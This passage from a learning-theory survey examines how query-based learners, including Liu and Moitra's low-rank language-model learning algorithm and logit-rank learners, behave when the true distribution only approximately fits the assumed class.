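Under this definition, the rank can depend on how the oracle continues impossible prefixes. Suppose the first of 40 bits is always 0 and the rest are fair coin flips. If an oracle also continues prefixes that start with 1 by flipping fair coins, all columns are equal and the rank is 1. Another oracle could continue every 20-bit prefix that starts with 1 by repeating it. There are 524,288 such prefixes, each with a different future, so the rank rises above half a million even though the distribution is the same. Kakade and colleagues therefore define rank through the oracle's conditional probabilities. For hidden Markov models, they assume that all states are equally likely after an impossible history.

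Their first algorithm uses an oracle that returns exact conditional probabilities to learn any distribution of low rank *r* over binary sequences in polynomial time. It generalizes L*, Angluin's algorithm for learning automata. For each length, the learner keeps a few histories and a few test futures, and records the probability of each future given each history in a matrix. It computes a provisional model from these matrices, then draws random sequences and compares the model's predictions with the true probabilities. When a prediction is wrong, the learner finds a new history and a new test future that raise the rank of one matrix by one. This can happen at most *rT* times for sequences of length *T*.

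The first history the algorithm uses at each length is a string of zeros. Under fair coin flips, 20 zeros have probability below one in a million, so the transcript bound is useless from the first queries at that length. This does not prove that the algorithm fails when the true distribution behaves unusually after 20 zeros, because the random sequences might lead it to better histories.

### Fidelity

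The second algorithm gets only samples, and sampling noise makes the linear algebra much harder. In noisy parity with α = 0.1, a particular 20-bit future that includes the label has probability 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ after histories of one parity and 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ after histories of the other. These probabilities differ by a factor of nine, but the absolute difference is only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Kakade and colleagues therefore divide each future's probability by its average over a set of basis histories. The two values become 1.8 and 0.2, which are easy to distinguish using samples.

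*Fidelity* measures how well this rescaling works. Let *M* be the matrix of futures and histories for length *t*, let *W* be the diagonal matrix of the histories' probabilities, and let *D* be the diagonal matrix of the futures' average probabilities over the basis. The distribution has fidelity Δ if every length has a basis of at most 1/Δ histories for which

$$\sigma_+\left(W^{1/2}M^{\top}D^{-1}M\,W^{1/2}\right)\ge\Delta,$$

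where σ₊ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in 1/Δ, the rank, the length, the number of symbols and 1/η. Noisy parity has fidelity (1 − 2α)²/2, or 0.32 at α = 0.1, regardless of the length. Some hidden Markov models have exponentially small fidelity, and Kakade and colleagues left open whether conditional samples are enough to learn them efficiently.

The special method for noisy parity relies on histories with a single 1, which almost never occur, and the parity attack exploits this. The general algorithm instead draws its histories at random from the distribution. When the fidelity is high, a random sample contains a good basis with high probability, although the proof requires a sample size of order 1/Δ⁸ times a logarithm. At Δ = 0.32, 1/Δ⁸ is about 9,000, for a problem where two histories would be enough.

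Even when the algorithm samples histories at random, some of its queries can be atypical because it also has to compare histories. To do this, it draws a future after one history and estimates that future's probability after another, one token at a time. If the first history is in French and the second in English, the algorithm has to query the next token after an English opening followed by several French words. Such a sequence almost never occurs, even though both histories may be common.

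### Spanning histories

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) removed the fidelity condition. Its algorithm learns any distribution of rank *r* using conditional samples, in time polynomial in *r*, the length, the number of symbols and 1/η. The algorithm first finds a small set of representative histories, then uses them to generate new sequences.

The representative histories form a *barycentric spanner*, meaning that the column of future probabilities for any other history is a linear combination of their columns, with coefficients between −1 and 1. Such a set always exists, because the *r* columns that span the largest volume have this property. By Cramer's rule, when another column is written as a combination of these, the absolute value of each coefficient is the factor by which the volume changes if the new column replaces the corresponding one. No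 replacement can increase the volume, so this factor is at most 1.

Small coefficients limit how much estimation errors grow. Suppose the future is a single coin flip and the learner represents every history as a combination of two, after which heads has probability 0.50 and 0.52. A history with a 0.8 probability of heads is then −14 times the first plus 15 times the second, so errors of 0.01 in the two estimates can add up to 0.29. If the two probabilities were instead 0.2 and 0.8, the coefficients for any probability between them would be at most 1.

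In practice, the learner starts with some set of histories and swaps in a candidate whenever expressing it in terms of the current set requires a coefficient above 2. Each swap at least doubles the volume, so the process soon ends. The final set covers most histories the distribution produces but may miss some very rare ones.

### Change of basis

In a small example of spanning histories, the first symbol of each sequence is A, B or C, and the remaining symbols are flips of a single coin. The coin lands heads with probability 0.2 after A and 0.8 after B. After C, the coin is equally likely to be either of these two. The distribution of futures after C is therefore the average of the distributions after A and B, so A and B span all histories of length one.

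To continue from C, the learner computes the probability of heads as ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5. Suppose it draws heads. By Bayes' rule, the weights on "A, heads" and "B, heads" are now ½ × 0.2/0.5 = 0.2 and ½ × 0.8/0.5 = 0.8, so the next flip is heads with probability 0.68. In general, if *c*<sub>h</sub> are the coefficients for the current history *x*, then after the next token *o*

$$\Pr[\,\cdot\mid xo]=\sum_h c_h\,\frac{\Pr[o\mid h]}{\Pr[o\mid x]}\,\Pr[\,\cdot\mid ho].$$

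The histories *ho* on the right are one token longer and may not be in the next spanning set, so the learner rewrites each one in terms of that set. Liu and Moitra call this a *change of basis*. It lets the learner track a few coefficients instead of storing something for each of exponentially many histories.

### Projection in relative entropy

Repeated changes of basis can make the coefficients and their errors grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. The true future can be written with small coefficients, so the learner can replace its estimate *w* with the nearest combination that has small coefficients. If it measures distance by total variation, this correction can double the error. The replacement is at least as close to *w* as the true future *z* is, so the triangle inequality guarantees only that it is at most twice as far from *z* as *w* was. Doubling the error at each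 of 40 tokens multiplies it by about a trillion.

Liu and Moitra avoid this by using *relative entropy*, also called KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Let *z*\* be the distribution that minimizes KL(*z*\* ‖ *w*) over the convex set of allowed combinations, and suppose that *z* is also in this set. Moving from *z*\* a little towards *z* cannot reduce the minimum, which gives

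$$\sum_x\big(z(x)-z^*(x)\big)\ln\frac{z^*(x)}{w(x)}\ge0.$$

The part of the sum with *z*\*(*x*) is KL(*z*\* ‖ *w*), which is never negative, so the part with *z*(*x*) is not negative either. That part equals KL(*z* ‖ *w*) − KL(*z* ‖ *z*\*). The projection therefore never increases the divergence from the truth, and the errors of successive steps add up instead of multiplying. The learner has to solve a convex optimization problem for every token it generates. In the full proof, Liu and Moitra also use a truncated form of relative entropy to handle combinations that give some futures negative probabilities.

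### Closeness after every prefix

Liu and Moitra's analysis already allows for some misspecification. The learner cannot observe exact probabilities, so it estimates and stores the next-token distribution at each prefix it visits. The stored estimates define a distribution that is close to a low-rank one but does not have low rank itself. The proof requires the next-token distributions of these two to be within a small β of each other after every prefix, where β is one over a large polynomial in the rank, the length and the other parameters. This part of the proof works the same way whether the deviation comes from sampling noise or from a true distribution that never had low rank.

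Closeness after every prefix is a much stronger condition than a small total variation distance between sequence distributions. If the next-token distributions are within 0.0001 after every prefix, the distributions over 40-token sequences are within 0.004 in total variation distance. But two sequence distributions can be very close even when their next-token distributions are far apart after some prefix. In the example where 20 heads lead to 20 more, the total variation distance is below one in a million, but after the first 20 heads, the next flip is always heads under one distribution and heads half the time under the other. The next-token distributions are ½ apart at that prefix, so the analysis doesn't apply.

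Neither kind of closeness holds for current language models. Golowich and colleagues report that if we sample a reasonable number of histories from such a model, their futures hardly overlap, so no column is close to a combination of the others. Moitra makes the same point in *Vignettes in Learning Theory I*, noting that the matrix contains a large identity matrix. Any model that can repeat any text on request produces one, because each text has its own future. These models are much closer to low rank when the matrix contains log-probabilities.

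### How unlikely the queries can become

For the change of basis, the learner needs to know the futures of its spanning histories with each possible token appended. It therefore chooses the spanning histories of length *t* + 1 from a large random sample of histories and from the spanning histories of length *t* with every token appended. An extended history can be extended again at the next length, so after 40 steps a spanning history may consist entirely of tokens that the learner appended rather than sampled from the distribution.

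Golowich and colleagues point out that at each step the learner might choose a token with more than twice the probability it has under the model, so the excess can grow exponentially with the length. With fair coin flips, a learner that always appended heads would choose each token with probability 1 instead of ½. Over 40 tokens, that factor of 2 per token compounds to 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. A prefix that begins fewer than one in a trillion random sequences could then appear in every run. If the truth departed from the class only after that prefix, the gap would be below 10⁻¹², but the learner could still encounter the discrepancy in every run.

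The selection rule may even favor such prefixes. A candidate enters the spanning set when the current members cannot express it with small coefficients, and a history after which the true distribution is unusual is likely to be hard to express this way. The learner also takes futures drawn after one history and computes their probabilities after another, as in Kakade and colleagues' algorithm, which produces more unlikely queries.

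Golowich and colleagues conclude only that trouble "cannot be ruled out". They describe queries that Liu and Moitra's learner could make, but they don't give a distribution on which it fails, as we can for the parity learner. A single strange history might do little harm. Most of the candidates for the spanning set are random histories, and the selection procedure has no fixed limit on the number of spanning histories, so the strange one could become an extra member that isn't needed to represent ordinary histories. Many strange histories would be harder for the learner to handle. Among 60-bit prefixes, a gap of one in a trillion leaves room for about a million strange ones, each with its own continuation.

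The learner could test whether its model is bad. Kakade and colleagues prove that if the model's probability for each next symbol is off by at most β on average, over random prefixes of each length, then the total variation distance between the model and the true distribution is at most (*T* + 1)*k*β/2 for strings of length *T* over an alphabet of *k* symbols. For 40 bits this bound is 41β, so an average error of 0.0012 guarantees a distance of at most about 0.05. The test uses only prefixes drawn from the true distribution, and a tiny gap hardly affects it. But estimating one next-bit probability to within 0.0012 takes more than 100,000 conditional samples, and a learner whose model fails the test still needs another way to find a good one.

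## Conditions under which the robustness returns

A learner that chooses its queries can lose its guarantee because a small error in the model doesn't limit how often the learner queries the inputs where the model is wrong. A designer can limit those queries by controlling what the learner asks or by assuming more about the truth. This usually requires extra queries or gives up some of the problems that queries had made easy.

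### Bounded coverage

Consider the run in which the nearest member *g* answers the queries. Let *P*<sub>i</sub> be the distribution of the *i*-th query in that run, averaged over the learner's coin tosses and any random examples it draws. The *coverage ratio* *C* is the largest value of *P*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)/*D*(*x*) over all queries *i* and inputs *x*. For the bad set *B*,

$$P_i(B)=\sum_{x\in B}P_i(x)\le C\sum_{x\in B}D(x)=C\varepsilon.$$

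Putting this into the transcript bound for *n* queries gives

$$\Pr[\text{error on } f>\eta+\varepsilon]\le\delta+nC\varepsilon.$$

Random samples have a coverage ratio *C* of 1, which gives the original coupling bound. With *n* = 1,000 queries, *C* = 10 and a gap ε of one in a million, *nC*ε is 1%.

The queries can depend on each other, because the proof adds up their separate probabilities. Suppose a learner asks about a uniformly random string and then about the same string with its first bit flipped. The first query determines the second, but each is uniformly random on its own, so *C* is 1 if the data are uniform too.

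A query that the learner always makes has *C* = 1/*D*(*x*), which is about 10¹⁵ for the fixed strings of the 50-bit parity learner. For a learner that picks from a pool of *N* random points, *C* is at most *N*, since an input can only be a query if it is in the pool. (The pool bound of *N*ε is still better than *nN*ε, because a clean pool protects all the queries at once.)

If the truth departs from the class exactly where the ratio is largest, a query hits the bad set with probability *C*ε, so the bound cannot be improved without knowing more about the errors. A learner whose ratio is large only on rare inputs can use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality instead, which gives

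$$P_i(B)\le\sqrt{\varepsilon\cdot\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[(P_i(x)/D(x))^2\big]}.$$

If the mean square is 4 and the gap is one in a million, each query hits the bad set with probability at most 0.2%. The square root makes this a much weaker guarantee than *C* = 2 would give.

Reinforcement learning has its own version of this condition. A learner takes actions that move it from state to state, and it looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that collects a high reward. The *concentrability coefficient* compares the states a policy can reach with the states in the data. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) explain that when this coefficient is finite, a model with a small average error is good enough, whereas classical results needed a small error in every state. They also call the assumption of a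 finite coefficient "quite limiting". For example, a binary tree with 20 levels has 524,288 leaves, so any data distribution gives some leaf a probability of at most 1/524,288. A policy can always reach that leaf, so the coefficient is at least 524,288. Some methods need only a starting distribution that covers the states an optimal policy tends to visit.

### Randomized queries

A small change gives the parity learner a coverage ratio of 1. To find out whether position *i* is in the secret set, it draws a uniformly random string *r* and asks about *r* and about *r* with bit *i* flipped. For an exact parity, the two labels differ precisely when *i* is in the set. Each string is in the bad set with probability ε, so the comparison is wrong with probability at most 2ε. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) proves more generally that if *f* is within ε of a parity, then for any fixed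 string *x* and a uniformly random *y*, *f*(*y*) + *f*(*x* + *y*) modulo 2 is the parity's label for *x* with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

Repetition now helps, because each repeated comparison uses new strings. At ε = 0.01, a comparison is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over 15 comparisons is wrong with probability below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The learner can use the same *r* for all 50 positions, so each repetition takes 51 queries and all 15 take 765, compared with 50 for the original learner. The repaired learner fails with probability below 10⁻⁸.

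The coverage bound explains only part of this. With *C* = 1 it covers only gaps well below 1/765, but at ε = 0.01 the transcript contains between seven and eight wrong labels on average, which the majority vote corrects for. With enough repetitions, the method works for any gap below 1/4. At exactly 1/4, the nearest parity may not be unique. Two parities disagree on half of all strings, and a function that agrees with each of them on half of those strings, and with both on the rest, is at distance 1/4 from both.

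Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed this idea, *self-correction*, for computer programs that may contain mistakes. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarizes their scheme, which first tests whether the program is right often enough and, if it passes, uses it to compute correct answers with any required confidence.

For parities, the test draws *x* and *y* at random and checks whether *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*). O'Donnell gives a short proof that it works. Write labels as 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, and let the *Fourier coefficient* $\hat f(S)$ be the average of *f* times the parity on *S*. This equals one minus twice the distance from *f* to that parity. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so

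$$\Pr[\text{pass}]=\frac12+\frac12\sum_S\hat f(S)^3\le\frac12+\frac12\max_S\hat f(S)=1-\text{distance to the nearest parity}.$$

A function at distance 0.01 or more has at least a 1% chance of failing each test. If the function passes 300 tests in a row, which takes 900 queries, the learner can be 95% confident that the distance is below 0.01 and that self-correction will work.

For gaps above 1/4, the learner may have to settle for a list of candidates. A parity that agrees with *f* on 60% of strings has a coefficient of 0.2, and at most 25 coefficients can be that large, because their squares sum to at most 1. Goldreich and Levin's algorithm finds them all. According to *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025), this takes on the order of *n* log *n* queries.

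Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour used a search of this kind in 1993 to learn decision trees from queries under uniform inputs. The algorithm goes through the positions in order and decides for each whether to include it in the set. After *k* positions it has several partial sets *S*, and for each it estimates the total squared coefficient of all the ways to complete it:

$$W(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(y,z)\,f(y',z)\,\chi_S(y)\,\chi_S(y')\big].$$

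Here *y* and *y*′ are independent random strings of *k* bits, *z* is a random string for the remaining positions, and χ<sub>S</sub> is the parity on *S*. The algorithm drops every partial set whose weight is too small to contain a large coefficient. With a cutoff of 0.04, at most 25 partial sets remain after each step, so for 50 positions the algorithm makes at most about 2,500 estimates instead of trying 2⁵⁰ sets.

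Both strings in each pair are uniformly random, so replacing *f* with *g* changes the product with probability at most 2ε, and the weight by at most 4ε. If ε is 0.001, every weight changes by at most 0.004, wherever an adversary puts the errors. Angluin and colleagues had expected the algorithm to withstand persistent random errors because it uses queries only to estimate probabilities.

Self-correction needs an algebraic relation between labels at different inputs. The class with the hidden key has no such relation, and randomizing the queries cannot recover the key if the true labels do not contain it. The learner must also know the data distribution, because uniformly random queries can have a large coverage ratio when the data are not uniform.

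### Queries near real examples

A learner that doesn't know the data distribution can start from real examples and change them slightly. The idea came from a failed experiment in 1992, when Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried to teach a computer to tell handwritten digits apart using a query algorithm Baum had developed. The algorithm starts with images of two different digits, say a 5 and a 7, and does a binary search along the line between them to find where the label changes.

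*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes Lang and Baum's experiment in detail. Lang and Baum worried that people would make mistakes if the computer flashed up one image after another, so they let people move through the images with a mouse and click on one at the edge of recognizability. Three learners that used ordinary labelled examples did better than the query learner. So did a baseline that made no queries and put a flat boundary halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line between them. Only a randomly tilted boundary through the midpoint did worse.

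Angluin and colleagues describe a typical query as a random-looking blur between a 5 and a 7, about which people gave very inconsistent answers. In earlier tests, Baum and Lang had used artificial neural networks to define the correct answers, so the answers were reliable. They contrasted query learning with the standard training method, which on the larger networks was still stuck after 150 hours of computing and fit only 90% of the training data.

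The digit experiment is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unusual queries. Bary objects that finding the edge between two digits is an unnatural task and that the query learner didn't use further random examples. Inconsistent answers are also a different problem from a fixed truth outside the model class.

Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2012), in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, suggest restricting the learner to *r*-local queries, which differ from some random training example in at most *r* bits. They give the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor could probably make sense of a real patient's record with a few entries changed, but not of a record an algorithm made up. The repaired parity learner already works this way when the data are uniform, since it can take its random input from the training examples and flip one bit.

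A query can be unsafe even when it is close to a real example. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) describes a learner for certain formulas made of AND conditions joined by OR. The learner takes each positive example and flips one bit at a time. If the label stays 1, it concludes that the bit doesn't matter and leaves it out of the condition it builds from that example. It then discards any condition that also holds for a negative example in a second sample.

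Suppose the data are uniform over strings with an even number of 1s, and the label of each is its first bit. Flipping one bit of any of these strings gives a string with an odd number of 1s, which has probability zero. If the true label of all those odd strings is 1, the learner leaves out every bit. The resulting condition holds for every string, so the learner discards it and always predicts 0. It is wrong half the time, even though the gap is exactly zero and every query was within one bit of a real example.

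Awasthi and colleagues' main results assume that the data distribution is *locally α-smooth*, meaning that flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a factor of α. A learner that flips a fixed set of *r* bits in a random example then has a coverage ratio of at most α<sup>r</sup>. For uniform data, α is 1. If each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.8, α is 4, and flipping ten bits can give a ratio of about a million. Awasthi and colleagues allow on the order of log *n* flips, which keeps α<sup>r</sup> polynomial in *n* for constant α.

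This calculation requires the learner to choose which bits to flip independently of the example. A learner that looks at the example first could turn many examples into the same strange neighbor. A 1,000-bit string has more than 10²³ neighbors within ten flips, so even with uniform data the coverage ratio can in principle get that large.

Awasthi and colleagues can learn decision trees of polynomial size with order log *n* flips when the bits are independent and none is too predictable. They can also learn polynomials with few terms under any locally smooth distribution, and a version of this algorithm tolerates persistent random errors. They could not use Kushilevitz and Mansour's search directly, because the two strings in a pair typically differ in about half of the first *k* positions. Instead they grow small sets one position at a time and randomize only the positions in each set. The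 families of parities they examine then overlap, so more families may pass the cutoff. They use the fact that a decision tree's large coefficients are concentrated on small sets to prove that the number stays manageable.

Locality has a price. For uniform inputs and formulas made of ANDs joined by OR, the local learner takes time $n^{O(\log\log n)}$, while a learner with unrestricted queries takes polynomial time. If the number of flips is constant, Awasthi and colleagues prove that queries do not help agnostic learners under uniform inputs at all. (The repaired parity learner is no counterexample, because it works only for gaps below 1/4.)

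*Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* shows that, without smoothness, even queries that flip *n*^0.99 bits do not help to learn automata. If each bit is copied 2*q* + 1 times and the true label depends only on the majority value in each block of copies, then flipping at most *q* bits of an example leaves every majority unchanged, and the query returns a label the learner already has. An automaton can compute these majorities as it reads, so an efficient learner that succeeded with such queries would yield an efficient learner of automata from random examples alone, which is impossible under the usual cryptographic assumptions.

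There is some evidence that people can answer local questions. Bary asked annotators to judge the sentiment of tweets and to give more than a label. These requests resembled queries that make one change to an example. The learner got better results from fewer examples, and the annotators did not need to be experts.

### Closeness on every possible query

A slightly wrong model is also harmless to a learner that chooses its queries if the truth and the nearest member of the class nearly agree on every query. If each answer is a random sample, as with a conditional sampling oracle, and the two answer distributions for every query are within β in total variation distance, then the answers can be coupled to differ with probability at most β. The learner therefore sees a difference within *q* queries with probability at most *q*β. This bound holds for any query strategy and doesn't involve a coverage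 ratio.

Liu and Moitra's analysis needed this kind of closeness after every prefix. A small gap does not ensure it, and ordinary data cannot confirm it for prefixes that never occur. For functions with labels 0 and 1, two close answers must be equal, so the condition would leave no bad set.

Numerical answers are harder. If the truth gives 0.5001 where the class gives 0.5, the transcripts differ after one query, so coupling is useless. A learner has to tolerate small errors in the answers, and its output may be much less accurate than the answers.

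Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study this for linear models. A learner has *k* actions to choose from, each described by *d* numbers. It can query an action to see its exact reward, and its goal is to find an action whose reward is close to the best. Each action's reward is within β of the same linear function of its *d* numbers.

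Even so, the learner may have to try almost every action. In high dimensions, many unit vectors can be nearly at right angles to one another. If *d* is at least 8 ln(*k*)/β², there are *k* unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are all at most β in absolute value, and we can assign one to each action. Suppose that action *i* pays 1 and all the others pay 0. The linear function that takes the inner product with action *i*'s vector gives 1 for action *i* and at most β, in absolute value, for the others. The rewards are thus linear to within β everywhere, but the learner sees only zeros until it tries action *i*. With a million actions and β = 0.1, 11,053 dimensions are enough, and the learner needs about 500,000 queries on average.

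More generally, for any η > β there are feature vectors for which finding an action within η of the best takes at least

$$\frac12\exp\left(\frac{d-1}{8}\Big(\frac{\beta}{\eta}\Big)^2\right)$$

queries. With 1,001 dimensions and η = 2β, this is about 2 × 10¹³. Once η reaches about β√*d*, the exponent is only about 1/8 and the bound no longer says anything.

At that accuracy, a fairly simple method works. The learner picks a small set of actions, with weights ρ(*a*), that represents all directions well. It queries each of them once and fits a linear function by weighted least squares. Let *G* be the matrix Σ ρ(*a*)*aa*<sup>⊤</sup>. If the rewards deviate from linearity by at most β, the fitted value for an action *b* is off from the linear function by at most

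$$\beta\sum_a\rho(a)\,|b^\top G^{-1}a|\le\beta\sqrt{b^\top G^{-1}b}\le\beta\sqrt{2d}.$$

The first inequality holds because the average of a quantity is at most the square root of its average square. The second follows from a version of Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz's theorem on the design of experiments, which needs at most 4*d* log log *d* + 16 actions. For *d* = 1,000 and β = 0.001, about 7,700 queries are enough to find an action within 0.092 of the best, however many actions there are.

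When the learner trains and is tested on actions sampled at random from the same distribution, β is not multiplied by √*d*. Lattimore and colleagues give a mean squared error of order *d*/*n* + β² for this case. This average can be small even when the errors on a few actions are large. Those errors matter to a learner that picks the action with the highest predicted reward, because it may well pick one whose reward it has overestimated.

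Du and colleagues had found the same obstacle in reinforcement learning. In their binary tree with *H* levels, only one leaf has a reward, and nearly orthogonal vectors describe the states. A linear function can predict the future reward of every policy to within β in every state. But if β is above about √(*H*/*d*), the learner must try a number of paths exponential in *H*, even if it knows everything about the tree except the rewards. If the optimal policy's future reward were exactly linear, a polynomial number of paths would be enough in a deterministic system like this one. Random feature vectors almost always produce the hard case.

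### What a learner can check

A learner can use fresh labelled examples to detect a bad classifier, as in the parity attack, but a failed check doesn't tell it how to find a better one. Checking the assumptions behind a learner is harder. Randomized parity queries are safe if the data are uniform, but testing uniformity in total variation distance takes about 2<sup>n/2</sup> samples for strings of *n* bits. Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan therefore introduced *testable learning* in 2023. A testable learner may refuse to answer, but it must answer if the data follow the distribution it was designed for. Any answer must have an error within η of the best member's, whatever the data distribution and the truth are.

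Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, prove that queries give a testable learner little speed-up. If a testable learner with queries runs in time *t*, then an agnostic learner for the same distribution can use random examples alone and run in time polynomial in *t*. With uniform inputs and queries, an agnostic learner can learn functions that depend on only *k* of *n* bits in time 2<sup>O(k)</sup> multiplied by a polynomial in *n*. If sparse noisy parities are as hard to learn as theorists believe, a testable learner cannot learn these functions in time *n*<sup>o(k)</sup>, even with queries.

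The proof turns the learner into a device that distinguishes structured labels from random ones. In the simplest case, the inputs are uniform, and the labels either follow some member *g* of the class exactly or are coin tosses. We choose a random function *f*, keep only the examples whose labels agree with *f*, and run the learner on them, answering its queries with *f*.

If the labels are coin tosses, we keep each example with probability ½ regardless of its input, so the inputs stay uniform and the learner has to answer. Its output will be wrong on about half of a separate test set. If the labels follow *g*, the inputs we keep all come from the half of the domain where *f* and *g* agree. The best member then has error zero, so the learner must either find a good classifier or refuse. So a refusal or a low test error indicates structure, and a high test error indicates noise. An earlier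 theorem turns a version of this test that also handles imperfect fits into an agnostic learner.

In the structured case the gap is zero on the remaining data, but *f* disagrees with *g* on all other inputs. A uniformly random query lands on one of those inputs half the time. As in Feldman's proof, answers to queries about unseen inputs are useless. Lange and Qiao also prove a separate result about learners that, like Kushilevitz and Mansour's, use queries only to estimate averages. Together with known lower bounds, it implies that no efficient decision-tree learner of this type can be testable under the uniform distribution.

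The theorem does not rule out a learner that tolerates small gaps but may refuse to answer when the truth is far from the class. Its proof needs the learner to answer when the data are uniform and the labels are coin tosses, and in that case the truth is far from the class. A learner that may refuse can run the repaired parity algorithm, test the result on 300 real examples, and refuse if it gets any wrong. This test catches an error of 1% or more at least 95% of the time, so the learner will rarely give a bad answer under any data distribution. It will nearly always give an answer if the data are uniform and the gap is tiny. Lange and Qiao's barrier applies to learners that must compete with the best member of the class even when that member is poor.

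Testing the data distribution also takes fewer samples if the test only has to detect differences that matter to the learner. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) replace total variation distance with *fooling distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event in a limited collection, such as the events that small decision trees can describe. If the collection has VC dimension *d*, on the order of *d*/η² samples are enough to test whether a distribution equals a known one or differs from it by more than η in fooling distance. For 100-bit strings, a full test of uniformity takes on the order of 10¹⁵ samples, while the limited test with *d* = 100 and η = 0.05 takes on the order of 40,000.

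A query learner can use such a test to check whether a classifier learned under its assumed distribution will do as well on the real data. It first draws inputs from the assumed distribution, asks for their labels and learns a classifier from them. The error of any member of the class is the probability that it disagrees with the truth. If the real and assumed distributions give every such disagreement event probabilities that differ by at most τ, each member's error also differs by at most τ, so moving to the real data adds at most 2τ to the classifier's excess error. Bun and colleagues show how to carry out this test with queries to the truth and a tester for the class itself.

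In Lange and Qiao's construction, *f* and *g* disagree with probability ½ under the uniform distribution and with probability zero on the remaining data. The new test would detect this from a moderate number of samples. But it may have to search the class for *g*, which can take a very long time, so the two results are compatible.

According to Bun and colleagues, queries can also let a testable learner return a member of the class. Earlier testable learners for halfspaces and decision trees generally returned some other function. For decision trees with *s* nodes and uniform inputs, the new learner takes time $(n/\eta)^{O(\log(s/\eta))}$, about the same as before. Bun and colleagues also give a learner that returns a member of the class without queries, with an error of at most three times the best member's plus η. If the best member's error is one in a million, the factor of three adds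 only two millionths, so a learner facing slight misspecification loses almost nothing by using random examples here.

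## Learning a language model from logit queries when it fits only on average

The repaired parity learner could randomize its queries because its designer knew that the inputs were uniform. Nobody knows a language model's distribution in advance, but a learner can sample from it. Golowich and colleagues give a learner that copies a language model through a logit oracle and builds its queries from such samples. Their guarantee holds even if the model fits the assumed class only on average, as long as the average is over the kind of sequence the learner queries.

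### Low logit rank

A *logit* here is a token's log-probability minus the average log-probability of all tokens in the same context. If there are only two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, their logits are 1.10 and −1.10. The *softmax* function turns logits back into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

For each history length, the *logit matrix* has a row for each history *h* of that length and a column for each pair of a future *f* and a next token *z*. Each entry is the logit of *z* after *h* followed by *f*. A model has *logit rank* *r* if all of these matrices have rank at most *r*.

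Consider noisy parity on three random bits, with secret positions 1 and 3 and noise rate 0.1. These are the logits of the label 1:

| First two bits | Third bit is 0 | Third bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| 01 | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| 11 | 1.10 | −1.10 |

Every row is the first row or its negative, so the rank is 1. The columns for the label 0 have the opposite signs, and those for the third bit contain only zeros, because that bit is a fair coin. The same holds for longer strings. Noisy parity therefore has logit rank 1. If it is as hard to learn as theorists believe, no efficient algorithm can learn every model of low logit rank from random samples alone.

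The logit matrix can also have low rank when a model copies earlier text. Suppose a model produces 20 random bits and then repeats them, getting each repeated bit wrong with probability 0.001. After the first 20 bits, the matrix of probabilities has rank 2²⁰. In the logit matrix, the entries for the next token after *j* repeated bits depend on the history only through bit *j* + 1. Every row is therefore a combination of 20 patterns, one for each bit, and the rank is 20.

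The same three researchers, Golowich, Liu and Shetty, had introduced the logit matrix two months earlier in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025). They prove there that a model has logit rank at most *r* exactly when a simple machine with a state of *r* numbers can generate its output. Each token multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, which may depend on the position, and another fixed matrix turns the state into the next logits. For noisy parity, the state is a single number that changes sign whenever a 1 appears in a secret position.

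### How closely real models fit

To test real models, Golowich and colleagues took up to 10,000 histories and as many futures from ordinary text, mainly Wikipedia, and joined every history to every future. For each future they kept the logits of the 50 most likely next tokens. They then computed the matrix's *singular values*, which are the sizes, from largest to smallest, of the rank-one pieces that add up to the matrix.

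In trained models, the *i*-th singular value was roughly proportional to *i*<sup>−a</sup>, with *a* slightly above one half. For the open model OLMo-7b, *a* was about 0.536. The squared error of the best rank-*r* approximation is the sum of the squares of the singular values after the *r*-th. If *a* is above one half, this sum converges, so a fixed rank achieves a given relative accuracy however large the matrix grows. If *a* is below one half, the required rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. Before training, the smaller OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374, so the low-rank structure comes from training, not the architecture.

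A fixed rank can still be very large. In their Stanford seminar slides, *ReFoRM Reading Group*, Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) give exponents for four small models that correspond to 0.56 or 0.57 on this scale. They conclude that a constant rank is enough for 99% accuracy. But if the power law held exactly and indefinitely with an exponent of 0.56, capturing 99% of the squared total would take a rank of about 10¹⁶.

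The guarantee for the query learner depends on the average absolute error of the logits. Golowich and colleagues measured this error for low-rank approximations of OLMo2-1b, another small open model, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures. It fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, doubling the rank removes about 7% of the error, and halving the error requires multiplying the rank by about a thousand.

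### Closeness on average

Golowich and colleagues define approximate logit rank using two independent samples *x* and *y* from the model. Choose two positions *s* < *t*. Take the first *s* − 1 tokens of *x*, put a uniformly random token *a* in position *s*, and continue with tokens *s* + 1 to *t* − 1 of *y*. Then compare the logit of a uniformly random next token *b* with the corresponding entry of a matrix *R*<sub>s</sub> of rank *r*. The model is close to logit rank *r*, with average error κ, if there are matrices *R*<sub>s</sub> such that for all *s* and *t*

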